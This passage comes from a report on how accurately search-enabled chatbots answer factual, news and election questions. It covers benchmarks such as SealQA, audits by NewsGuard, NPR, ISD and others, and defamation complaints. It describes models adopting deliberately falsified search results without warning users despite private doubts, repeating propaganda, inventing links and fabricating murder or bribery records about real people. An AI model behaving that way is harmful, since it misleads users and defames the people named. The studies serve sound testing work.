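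Some of the answers in the second row may be true. A BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language shipping reports give 10% to 12%. A model that gave the higher figure was marked wrong, even though it had reported its source accurately. The 32.7% therefore includes some disagreements between sources as well as false statements.

Every model did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers sent all the questions from servers in the United States, which may have moved English pages higher in the search results. The Hindi service also covers more local stories, and the models answered questions about those less accurately in every language.

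Searches that found nothing useful were mostly for local events and little-known names. Most local newspapers are also harder to find through a search engine than BBC News, so failed searches would probably cause an even larger share of the errors on questions about a town council.

### Searching too little or too much

A model that doesn't search can still avoid a false answer by abstaining. In the test by Pathirage and Srijomkwan, Mistral Small skipped the search on 152 news questions and chose "not enough information" on 90 of them. It apparently detected that it lacked the fact but didn't run the search that could have supplied it. Those 90 answers lowered its recall but added nothing false. Answering without a search and giving an outdated fact, such as the name of last year's mayor, lowers both recall and precision.

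Needless searches on well-known facts mostly waste time and money. They can do more damage when a question has no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) found this using a set of 1,188 questions. Half of them have no proper answer because they ask about the future, rest on a false assumption (such as how many eggs tigers lay), or leave out necessary information. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the US state. The right response to such questions is to decline or to ask what the user means.

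Nine models took the test with and without a Wikipedia search tool. Search raised their average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%. More than half of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by an average of only 2.5 points.

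One reason for the harm is that few web pages explain that a question has no answer. Models abstained about 90% of the time or more when everything they retrieved indicated that the question had no answer, but less than 20% of the time when everything seemed to support some answer. Telling six of the models that they could abstain raised their average abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 50% to 60% and lowered their accuracy on answerable questions by only 1.5 points.

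### Questions that contain a mistake

People often misremember the news they ask about. To test how models handle this, Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in each of 100 English questions and added the option "insufficient information to answer". For example, one article reported the Center for Progressive Reform's estimate that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question attributed the estimate to the Heritage Foundation, so answering 53% was wrong.

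| Model | Noticed the false premise | Chose the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

On unaltered questions from the same days, these four models scored between 88% and 96%. GPT-5 did little better than the 17% expected from guessing and accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

The low scores have different implications for users. Claude noticed most of the mistakes but often still chose a wrong option, so a user who saw its warning would at least know that something was wrong. Grok chose the right option more often than it noticed the mistake, so its users would get fewer warnings. The test is also small and deliberately tricky, so GPT-5's 19% is a poor estimate of how often it answers ordinary questions correctly.

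A false premise in a user's question can also spoil the search. Suppose a user asks why a mayor resigned in 2023, when she did not resign. A model that searches for "mayor resigned 2023" is likely to find someone else's resignation. Suzgun and colleagues describe the models as accepting the user's version of events and then looking for information that fits it.

### SealQA

Most tests of search use questions that a good search engine can answer easily. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses questions for which Google returns conflicting or unhelpful results. Six researchers worked on the questions for eight months, spending more than an hour on each. About 58% require telling similar people, things or events apart, and 9% are about politics.

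The test has three sets:

- Seal-0 has 111 questions. The team kept a question only if GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the mini versions of both and Llama 4 Scout all failed it in 10 to 15 attempts, with and without search.
- Seal-Hard has 254 questions, made up of Seal-0 and others that are nearly as difficult.
- LongSeal uses the Seal-Hard questions with supplied documents. One document contains or implies the answer, and the team hides it among others that look relevant but don't help.

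The table shows the share of questions each model got right. The GPT and o3 models used OpenAI's built-in search. For DeepSeek-R1, a program ran a Google search and put the results in the model's input.

| Model | Seal-0, no search | Seal-0, search | Seal-Hard, no search | Seal-Hard, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 13.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4% | 1.8% | 22.4% | 11.0% |
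| o3, high effort | not tested | 14.4% | not tested | 32.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 6.3% | 41.4% | 16.9% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 15.3% | 43.2% | 37.8% | 63.8% |

GPT-4.1 and its mini version scored zero because the team selected Seal-0 questions that those models failed. GPT-5's scores are more informative, since the team didn't use it to choose the questions. Search raised its score a great deal, but its 43% on Seal-0 is still far below the 95% that GPT-5-thinking reached with search on SimpleQA, whose answers are much easier to find. The team tested the GPT-5 models after publishing the questions and couldn't rule out that the models had found the answers online. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably score higher.

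The questions are also hard for people. Five researchers who had not written them tried 50 from Seal-Hard, with unlimited use of Google and 15 minutes per question. They averaged 38.8%, and the best scored 64.0%, while o3 scored 28.0% on the same 50 questions.

Search halved DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on Seal-Hard. The loss came from older and more stable facts. On questions whose answers never change, its accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2%, while on those that change within a year it rose slightly, from 6.2% to 7.8%. Bad search results seem to have replaced facts that the model already knew. (Another table in the same paper gives a smaller overall drop, from 19.3% to 15.4%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.)

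Results also depended on how the system searched. GPT-4.1 gained 5.5 points with OpenAI's built-in search but lost 0.4 when a program searched for the question directly and pasted in the results. Splitting the question into simpler ones before searching generally worked better than searching for it whole, but both methods lowered the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

More reasoning didn't reliably help. On Seal-0, o3 scored 11.7% at low effort, 17.1% at medium and 14.4% at high, while o4-mini fell from 6.3% to 5.4% to 4.5%. These scores are good evidence that longer reasoning doesn't solve the problem. Pham and colleagues suspect that it can make the problem worse, because a model that reasons at length over misleading pages is misled further. That is possible, but the evidence here is weak, since o4-mini's decline amounts to two answers out of 111.

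Adding unhelpful documents lowered accuracy on LongSeal. When the useful document came first, GPT-4.1-mini answered 32.7% of the questions correctly with 12 unhelpful documents after it and 29.5% with 30. GPT-4o-mini fell much further, from 24.0% to 3.9%. Both models could fit nearly all of this text in their input, so lack of room doesn't explain the drop.

On SealQA, GPT-4.1 got just 48.0% right and o3-mini 56.7%, even when given only the useful documents. Misreading caused only 3.3% of the errors in the BBC test, but its questions ask for a detail that an article states outright. Many SealQA questions require counting, reading a chart or combining several facts, so a model can have the right page and still get the answer wrong. Models showed the same weakness on HalluHard, which uses long legal and scientific sources.

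### Outdated and confusing sources

An old page does no harm if the fact hasn't changed. Xie and colleagues replaced a 2025 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018, and average accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed, from 71.4% to 71.1%. Presumably few of those answers had changed in seven years. But in Kale's questions about facts that had changed, poor sources caused almost half of Claude Haiku 4.5's failed searches. A test of stable facts is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles old pages on current office-holders.

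Accurate pages can also confuse a model. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) run Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which models forecast events that people bet on. They also tested models on 100 events that ended before October 2023, earlier than any of the models' training cutoffs, so the models might remember the outcomes and anyone could look them up. Each model gave a probability for every possible outcome, once from memory and once with sources from a web search.

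The test uses the Brier score, which for a single outcome is

(p − o)²

where p is the model's probability and o is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not. A model that gives 80% to something that happened scores 0.04, and one that gives 80% to something that did not happen scores 0.64, so lower is better.

Sources generally improved answers about widely covered events, such as big moves in stock indexes. But on the events that models remembered worst, adding sources often lowered the score further. Answers that required an exact figure for a particular day, such as a financial indicator or a political approval rating, were especially likely to get worse. One question asked for President Biden's approval rating on August 30, 2023. A page about approval ratings may list dozens of similar numbers with different dates, and the researchers think such detail interferes with the model's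 recall.

Scores on the worst-remembered events got worse, which is surprising because events chosen for their bad scores should tend to improve on a second try by luck alone. However, these were only some of the 100 events, and sources improved the average score on forecasts of future events. The finding is most relevant to questions that combine a name or number with an exact date, such as who chaired a committee in March 2019, answered from a page that lists every chair since 1990.

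### When a page contradicts a correct memory

A search can replace a right answer with a wrong one. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) takes the questions a model gets right from memory and measures what share it gets wrong with retrieval. In Kale's test, that share was about 14% for Claude Haiku 4.5, though some of that may be chance.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered search results to isolate the effect of a false page. They gave 14 models 418 factual questions and let them search without limit. Before a model received the results, another model rewrote them to support a false answer. In one example, the rewritten results named the former chancellor Olaf Scholz as Germany's current chancellor.

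When the false answer was plausible, the models adopted it 68.0% of the time on average. They adopted made-up names and absurd numbers or dates 36.9% of the time. When the results gave an answer to a different question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, the models repeated it 12.6% of the time.

Models adopted the plausible false answer 56.4% of the time on questions they had answered correctly in at least two of three tries without search. The rates ranged from 21.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 76.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. These questions are more telling than the full set because following a search result is reasonable when a model doesn't know the answer. In a smaller test of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, the rates were between 33% and 40%. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after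 reading the altered results.

These rates are much higher than Haiku's 14% because every result in the calculation contained a planted error. On the open web, false pages, including deliberate propaganda, usually appear alongside correct ones. The experiment measures what happens after the model receives a false answer, not how often it receives one.

Some models' visible reasoning sometimes included doubts about the search result, and even the right answer, but the models still gave the false answer from the search without warning the user. When instructed to verify results, models adopted false answers less often and largely kept their accuracy when the results were correct. Labelling a source as unreliable also helped somewhat.

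Always trusting memory over search would be no better than always trusting search. Suppose a model remembers one mayor and a web page names another. The page is probably right if the town has elected a mayor since the training cutoff, but the memory may be right if the page is ten years old. The conflict looks the same in both cases, so the model needs the date of the page or a second source to resolve it.

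In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) found that two models were less likely to follow a false sentence if they had already answered the question. When one false sentence came before each of 450 questions from the PopQA dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models gave their own answer before seeing the sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. These figures include questions the models couldn't have answered correctly anyway, so they don't measure how often the false sentence replaced a correct answer.

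False pages changed models' answers less often when the subject was well known. After giving its own answer, Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false claim on 84.6% of questions about the least popular subjects and 53.8% of those about the most popular. A false page is therefore more likely to change what a model says about a local councillor than about a president. Part of the reason may be that the model had never learned the correct facts about the councillor.

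Models also make the reverse mistake of trusting memory over a correct page. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which large models rejected documents that contradicted what they had learned. In the BBC test, overriding the evidence accounted for 8.2% of all errors and 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's. Gemini 3 Pro made few errors overall, so its 21.2% is a small number of answers.

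An unsuccessful search can keep a model from giving a correct answer. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model reported "insufficient information" after such a search, when it might have answered from memory. This is sensible if the model was unsure, but it lowers recall when the model's memory was right.

### Two people with the same name

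Suppose a user asks about the career of Jane Holt, an invented politician who is mayor of Ashby, and a complete answer would contain 10 facts. Another Jane Holt runs a property company in a different town, where a court once fined her. The model searches for "Jane Holt career" and finds the council's website, an article about the mayor, a business profile and a report of the fine. It learned little about either woman in training, so it has nothing in memory to show that the pages concern two people.

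The model writes a biography with 8 true facts about the mayor and 4 facts about the businesswoman, including the fine. Its precision is 8 out of 12, or 67%, and its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%.

Suppose the model searches for "Jane Holt mayor Ashby" instead and finds only the council's website. It gives 5 facts, all true. Its precision is 100%, but its recall is 50% because it missed the article with the rest of her career.

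Missed pages lower recall, which was Grok's main weakness in PolitNuggets. False, misread or misattributed pages lower precision, and they also lower recall if a false claim replaces a true one. F1 combines precision and recall, so the score alone doesn't show which one fell. Here the biography that mixes up the two women scores 0.73, and the short one scores 0.67, even though the first gives the mayor somebody else's court record.

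Citations may not expose the mistake, because the report of the fine is a real page that names Jane Holt. A reader has to check the town, the dates or the occupation to see that it is about another woman. An automatic checker that compares one claim at a time with its source could miss the mistake for the same reason.

A name alone can't show whether two records refer to the same person. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested five models on this problem with historical records from the Mongol world. Given only the names, every model failed on all five pairs of different people with identical names. Five pairs is a tiny sample, but no model could have told these people apart by name, and abstaining would have been sensible. With information from the sources, such as dates, relatives and political setting, the models did much better on the wider test, getting 88% to 100% right on 98 pairs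 in which the names were in different languages.

A search system can make the same check before it starts collecting facts. *mimeo* (2026), a program that gathers a notable person's public work, first runs one web search and uses a language model to judge whether the name could refer to several people. If so, it has the user choose one, or stops and asks for a more specific description. This check would reveal that there are two Jane Holts if both appeared in that first search. If only the businesswoman appeared, the program could collect the wrong person's record.

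## Audits of public assistants on news and elections

Most of the experiments described so far used questions written for a test, often with answers that a program could check. Journalists, fact-checkers and election groups have instead asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and other assistants the kinds of questions the public asks, and checked the answers against their own research. For questions about the 2026 US elections alone, they report failure rates from 0% to 90%. The assistants differ, but most of this spread comes from differences in what each group counted as a failure.

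### Finding the source of a news article

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a test of eight AI search tools with live web access, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave every tool an excerpt from each article, for a total of 1,600 queries. The tool had to give the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article among the first three results.

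*ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (The Next Web, 2026) reports results from a Tow Center test of eight tools. ChatGPT Search got 28% of its 200 queries completely right and 57% completely wrong. Perplexity had the lowest failure rate, 37%. Only ChatGPT Search answered every query, but the tools were generally bad at declining when they couldn't answer. They also made up links, and the paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than the free ones.

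An error in this test is a misattribution, so the 57% doesn't measure how often ChatGPT got the news itself wrong. Some of the publishers block the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages. A tool that can't read an article may be unable to identify it, but it can still report the failure.

Even a citation to a real article may not support the sentence it follows. Two studies of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, found very different rates of this problem. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine individual claims, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a study for the New York Times that found rates of 37% to 56%, depending on the model.

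The two results may not conflict if the second counts whole answers. Suppose one claim in nine lacks support and these claims are spread at random. The chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one of them is then

1 − (8/9)^n

which is 38% for four claims and 56% for seven. Unsupported also doesn't mean false. In the Washington University study, only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked a citation.

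### Repeating false claims and propaganda

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false stories, tests ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news. The Next Web reports that they repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over that year, more of the chatbots gained web search, and they declined fewer questions.

Search may have contributed to the rise from 18% to 35% by bringing in pages that make the false claims, but fewer refusals would raise the rate even without search. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 questions about false claims, declines 30, repeats the claim in 18 answers and debunks it in 52. If it answers those 30 too, and repeats the claim as often as it did in the other 70, it will repeat about 26 false claims in total. In this invented example, fewer refusals account for about half of the rise. The rest could come from search,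 a harder set of claims or changes in the models.

Another NewsGuard audit from 2025 looked at a Kremlin-linked network of websites that publishes millions of articles a year but has very few human readers. Leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in a third of the responses, according to *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites later research that attributes such cases mainly to "data voids", subjects with little reliable coverage. A search about an invented scandal, for example, may find only pages from the people who invented it.

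Chatbots did better than expected when NPR and NewsGuard jointly tested them in the summer of 2026. The team wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. One question neutrally asked whether the event had happened, and the other assumed it had. In mid-July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with internet access. NPR collected results from four search engines for comparison.

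An answer counted as a full debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, analyzed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots fully debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. For example, all six corrected the false premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled.

To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR used a looser standard. A chatbot failed if it did nothing to challenge the false story, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story. The chatbots failed less often by this standard, which is lenient to both. A results page passes with a single accurate link, even if the user clicks on a different one. A chatbot can pass with a late caveat. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally to the magazine *Le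 Point*, which never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

This result is weak evidence that chatbots have improved since 2025, because NPR notes that NewsGuard's own audits found a similar range of failure rates. It is mainly useful for comparing chatbots with what users would otherwise have read. Ordinary search results also mislead people, so a chatbot that fails on a quarter of these questions is not necessarily a worse source.

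The AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. Microsoft replied that its answers were based on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. The failed Bing queries that NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produce a summary, so repeating the test with the same questions would probably overstate Bing's overall improvement.

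The AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at about the same rate as the search engines listed them. Claude's answers included such sources more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The sources may have misled Claude, or it may have failed mainly on stories for which it could find few other sources.

A published fact check doesn't always improve models' answers. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in August that several models gave misinformation about fake images and other false claims before and after the charity wrote about them. A fact check can help a model with search only if the model finds it, as GPT-4o often did with PolitiFact's articles in the test by DeVerna and colleagues.

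### Voting rules in the 2026 US elections

Each American state sets its own voting rules, and legislatures and courts keep changing them. In 2024, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* had experts rate models' answers to questions about these rules. About half of the answers were judged inaccurate by a majority of the raters. Meta's Llama 2, for example, said Californians could vote by text message, which no state allows.

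The most detailed audit before the 2026 elections is *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies disinformation. In June 2026, the researchers collected 2,400 answers from six models with web search switched on. They asked each model 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish. To grade the answers to the ordinary questions, they compiled the correct information from official sources. A language model then flagged possible errors and omissions, and seven analysts assigned the grades.

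In English, 71% of the ordinary answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were accurate but left out something that could cause problems for a voter, such as a deadline. About 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong in some other way. The failure rate is therefore 29% if omissions count and 12% if they don't. Both rates are probably higher than the national average, because the researchers chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies.

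GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. Each model answered 150 ordinary questions in English, once each, so chance could easily explain the differences among those four, but not the gap between them and the top two.

Many of the errors look like outdated information. Every model except Gemini told Arizona voters that they had five business days after the election to fix a mismatched signature on a mail ballot, but the legislature had temporarily changed this to five calendar days. In at least one of the two languages, every model also missed a 2025 court ruling that Pennsylvania can't reject a mail ballot just because the voter wrote the wrong date on the envelope. All of these models could search, so outdated pages are a likely cause, as they were in Kale's test of changed facts.

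Whether a model got a fact right also depended on how the question was asked. Utah asks voters to write a four-digit identification number on their mail ballots, but in 2026 officials can accept a ballot without it by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked directly about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. In 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, the models mentioned the number nine times and explained the signature check four times. A laboratory test that asks for one fact at a time would show that the models know the rule, but it wouldn't show how rarely they mention it to a voter who doesn't know to ask.

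The share of answers that were accurate and complete was 71% in English but 55% in Spanish, mostly because the Spanish answers left more out. Suzgun and colleagues had attributed part of the models' poor results in Hindi to a lack of Hindi sources. A lack of sources explains the Spanish results less well, because the models cited much the same mix of sources in both languages.

The choice of sources explained little of the difference in accuracy between models. Government websites made up 95% of citations from GPT-5.5 but only 38% of those from Gemini, though these were the two most accurate models. None of the six models tended to cite partisan sites when answering ordinary questions. They cited news and social media more often when answering leading questions. On those questions, 20% of the citations from Muse Spark, Meta's model, were to social media, nearly all of them to Facebook and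 Instagram.

The models rejected the misleading claims in the leading questions about 90% of the time in both languages. Five of the six failed to reject a claim about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. Answers to such claims are hard to grade. North Carolina did throw out a 2018 congressional result over illegally handled absentee ballots, so a hedged answer may be partly right.

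States United, a nonprofit that works on election administration, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews in two rounds. In September and October 2025, it asked how to register to vote in six states and when their elections were. About 8% of ChatGPT's answers and 7% of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, it asked a wider range of questions about three states and found no errors in 402 responses.

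The score was perfect partly because, around February 2, Google began to answer many election questions with only a list of links, which contains no statements that could be false. At least 79 of the 402 responses were lists of this kind. ChatGPT kept writing full answers, so its improvement looks real, although the two rounds used different questions and states.

ChatGPT also gave an incomplete list in 89% of its answers about who was running for governor, though the people it named were real candidates. Arizona had at least nine declared candidates at the time, and every written answer about its governor's race left out at least one. States United found that the assistants relied heavily on Wikipedia for these questions and almost never linked directly to a state election site.

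Just before election day, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. The consultancy Dewey Square Group measured the error rates for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Its study covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search products, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR report, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% of the total contained mistakes serious enough to make someone miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day.

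The products varied widely around that average. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If each of the seven products answered the same number of questions, leaving out Claude and Copilot would lower the average to about 8%. The researchers also found that the chatbots used less trustworthy sites when asked about opponents' criticisms of a candidate.

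Anthropic objected that the researchers had tested Claude partly through its developer interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. Innovating for the Public Good responded that it had compared Claude's answers from that interface with those from its web version and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

NPR also tested whether five chatbots would recommend candidates in New York to three invented voters. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative voter a list of candidates. OpenAI replied that the experiment was designed to draw out such a response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that about 0.01% of Claude's conversations in the US involve requests for advice on who or what to vote for. Both companies addressed how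 often this happens, and neither disputed that a chatbot can recommend candidates after first declining.

### Why the error rates can't be ranked

Four of the audits produced both a strict and a broad count of failures on election questions:

| Audit | Strict count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| ISD, English | 12% outdated or wrong | 29% outdated, wrong or incomplete |
| States United, ChatGPT in 2026 | 0% with a factual error | 89% of lists of candidates for governor incomplete |
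| Innovating for the Public Good | 5.9% could mislead a voter | 13.9% outdated or inaccurate |
| Forum AI | 36% with a factual error | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or sources |

The last row comes from Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), which reports on a Forum AI study that put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. In the broad count, an answer with correct facts but poorly chosen sources is a failure. Neither of Forum AI's figures means that 90% of what chatbots tell voters is false.

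Even the strict counts measure different things. Forum AI counts an answer as wrong if it contains a single factual error, so longer answers are more likely to fail. States United does the same but found no errors, probably in part because it asked simple questions with official answers. ISD picked states where the rules had recently changed. The audits also took place months apart and covered different products. Forum AI asked chatbots about the news, while the Tow Center asked them to identify articles from excerpts. The Next Web cites the Forum AI study as evidence that the Tow Center's results from 2025 "have not improved", but chatbots could have become much better at either task without it showing in this comparison.

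These audits also can't show how much search contributed to the results without an error rate for the same products answering from memory. In the study for Innovating for the Public Good, 13.9% of the chatbots' answers were outdated or inaccurate. If the rate without search would have been 40%, search removed about two-thirds of the errors. If it would have been 10%, search made the answers less accurate. It is also unclear whether all seven products could search in that study, though Perplexity and Google's two search products are built around search.

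In ISD's data, when a model answered an ordinary question without citing a source, probably because it had not searched, only about a third of its answers were complete. In Spanish, fewer than one in ten were. This fits the experiments in which search improved answers to questions about recent changes. But weaker models may be the ones that skip searches, so the low rates could partly reflect which models and questions are in this group.

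### Vetted articles or the open web in Iceland

Einarsson and colleagues varied the sources but kept the questions the same. They tested Evrópuvefur, a government-funded but editorially independent service at the University of Iceland that answers questions about the European Union. Iceland was preparing for an August 2026 referendum on whether to resume talks about joining the union.

Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice. For one set of answers, the service supplied documents from its own archive of about 670 relevant articles, which experts wrote between 2011 and 2013. For the other set, the models searched the open web. Five social science students, whom the paper calls domain experts, reviewed 449 of the answers. The table shows the share of reviews in which an answer met each criterion.

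| Criterion | Archive, all reviews | Web, all reviews | Archive, if it answered | Web, if it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 49% | 92% | | |
| Factually accurate | 71% | 81% | 89% | 85% |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 85% | 79% | 92% | 81% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 52% | 67% | 87% | 72% |

The archive often had nothing on a question about 2026, and the model then usually admitted this. The reviewers tended to mark such answers down on other criteria too, which explains why the archive looks less accurate in the first column. Among answers that did address the question, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Supplying vetted documents therefore cost a great deal of recall without clearly making the remaining answers more accurate, though it did make them more publishable. (These last comparisons are rough, because the archive and the web answered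 different sets of questions.)

The reviewers flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of the web answers they examined. The figure for the archive was 6%, but the two rates are not comparable because reviewers could flag archive articles only as outdated. The web answers cited almost six sources each on average, and reviewers flagged only about 10% of those sources, most often because a page came from a partisan outlet or was an opinion piece.

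The study by Einarsson and colleagues suggests that many answers with a questionable source still read well, so readers can't rely on style to spot them. The researchers go further and conclude that fluent, relevant answers are no sign of sound sources, but their evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. Answers with a flagged source did slightly worse on all four criteria they cite. For example, 84% were free of hallucinations, compared with 92% of the other answers. None of the four differences was statistically significant, but with only 187 web answers, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

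Telling the model which sites to trust had little effect. In a separate experiment, the researchers compared answers generated with and without a list of trusted sites in the instructions. Listed sites received 21% of citations with the list and 12% without it. A service can instead enforce such a list in software, but then whoever maintains the list decides which sources citizens see about a contested vote.

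### Answers that change from day to day

Laboratory tests usually measure one version of a model in one setup, but companies keep adjusting the products people use, and people may get a different answer each time they ask. Full Fact's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) covers the 22 questions they graded by hand. They scored the answers on factual accuracy, timeliness, consistency, openness about sources and uncertainty, and "civic responsibility", which includes balance.

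The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive ones. But some presented outdated information as current or gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases, a model gave clearly inconsistent answers over time. An audit that asks each question once, as ISD's did, can still estimate an average error rate across many questions, but it doesn't measure whether the answer to a particular question will change from one day to the next.

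The format of an answer can also change. In February 2026, Google replaced its written election summaries with links, and the average number of sources rose from 3.7 to 9.6, but the text explaining them disappeared. The summaries returned temporarily on some later days. States United asked Google's AI to explain the change, and its answer included accuracy, publishers' concerns and making money from search. States United treats this answer as an admission by the company, but it is poor evidence of Google's motives because the model may have produced a plausible explanation rather than the real one.

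Small technical differences can also affect which sources a model cites. In the main Icelandic test, the model never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source, in 287 web answers. In the experiment with the list of trusted sites, the same model cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The two tests used the same questions and search tool and nearly the same instructions, but the researchers ran them a few days apart and changed the format in which the model returned its citations.

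Auditors can run thousands of questions through developer interfaces, which ISD used for five of its six models, but the app that a voter opens may use different instructions, safeguards and search results. Auditors who type every question into the public product, as NewsGuard did for NPR, avoid this problem but can ask far fewer questions.

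## Documented false statements about named people

A false statement about a named person mostly harms that person, who may never see the answer. Some people who found out have complained publicly or sued, and their letters and court filings often preserve the product's answer. In a few cases, they also indicate whether the false statement came from a model's memory or from a search.

### Brian Hood and the bribery scandal

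Brian Hood blew the whistle on Securency, a subsidiary of Australia's central bank, for bribing officials in Indonesia, Malaysia and Nepal, according to The Courier, a local newspaper. After he became mayor of Hepburn Shire in November 2022, members of the public told him that ChatGPT answers listed him among the guilty. Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023) reports that ChatGPT's false answers included a claim that he had served time in prison for bribery. An article from UTS (2024), a university in Sydney, reports that a question about Hood's role in the scandal produced a milder false answer, that he had been involved in paying bribes.

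ChatGPT generally couldn't search the web in early 2023, so the error almost certainly came from memory. Before Hood became mayor, much of what the web contained about him probably concerned the scandal. A model could learn from this to associate his name with Securency and bribery without learning his role in the case. It might then treat him as a suspect, since most people named in reports of a bribery case are suspects. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* mentions a similar error, in which a chatbot described a court reporter as the perpetrator of crimes he had written about.

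Hood planned to sue OpenAI but later gave up, so no court examined how ChatGPT had produced the answer. He told The Courier that a case would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, which he couldn't afford.

### Arve Hjalmar Holmen, before and after search

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian who has never held public office or been in the news for a crime. When he asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) quotes the full answer, which reads like a short news report and includes the boys' ages, the month of their supposed deaths and a claim that the case shocked Norway.

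Holmen does have three sons and comes from Trondheim, and the age gap in the story was close to the real one. Noyb, an Austrian privacy group, doesn't establish how these details got into the answer. Trondheim is a reasonable guess for a Norwegian, but the three sons are harder to explain. They could still be a coincidence, because people have more reason to complain about a false biography when some of its details are true, which makes chance matches more likely to be reported.

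Holmen contacted OpenAI and received a standard reply. In March 2025, noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and adjust its model, and suggested a fine. According to heise online, OpenAI had said in an earlier dispute over a person's date of birth that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts. Blocking a prompt hides the answer without changing the model's parameters.

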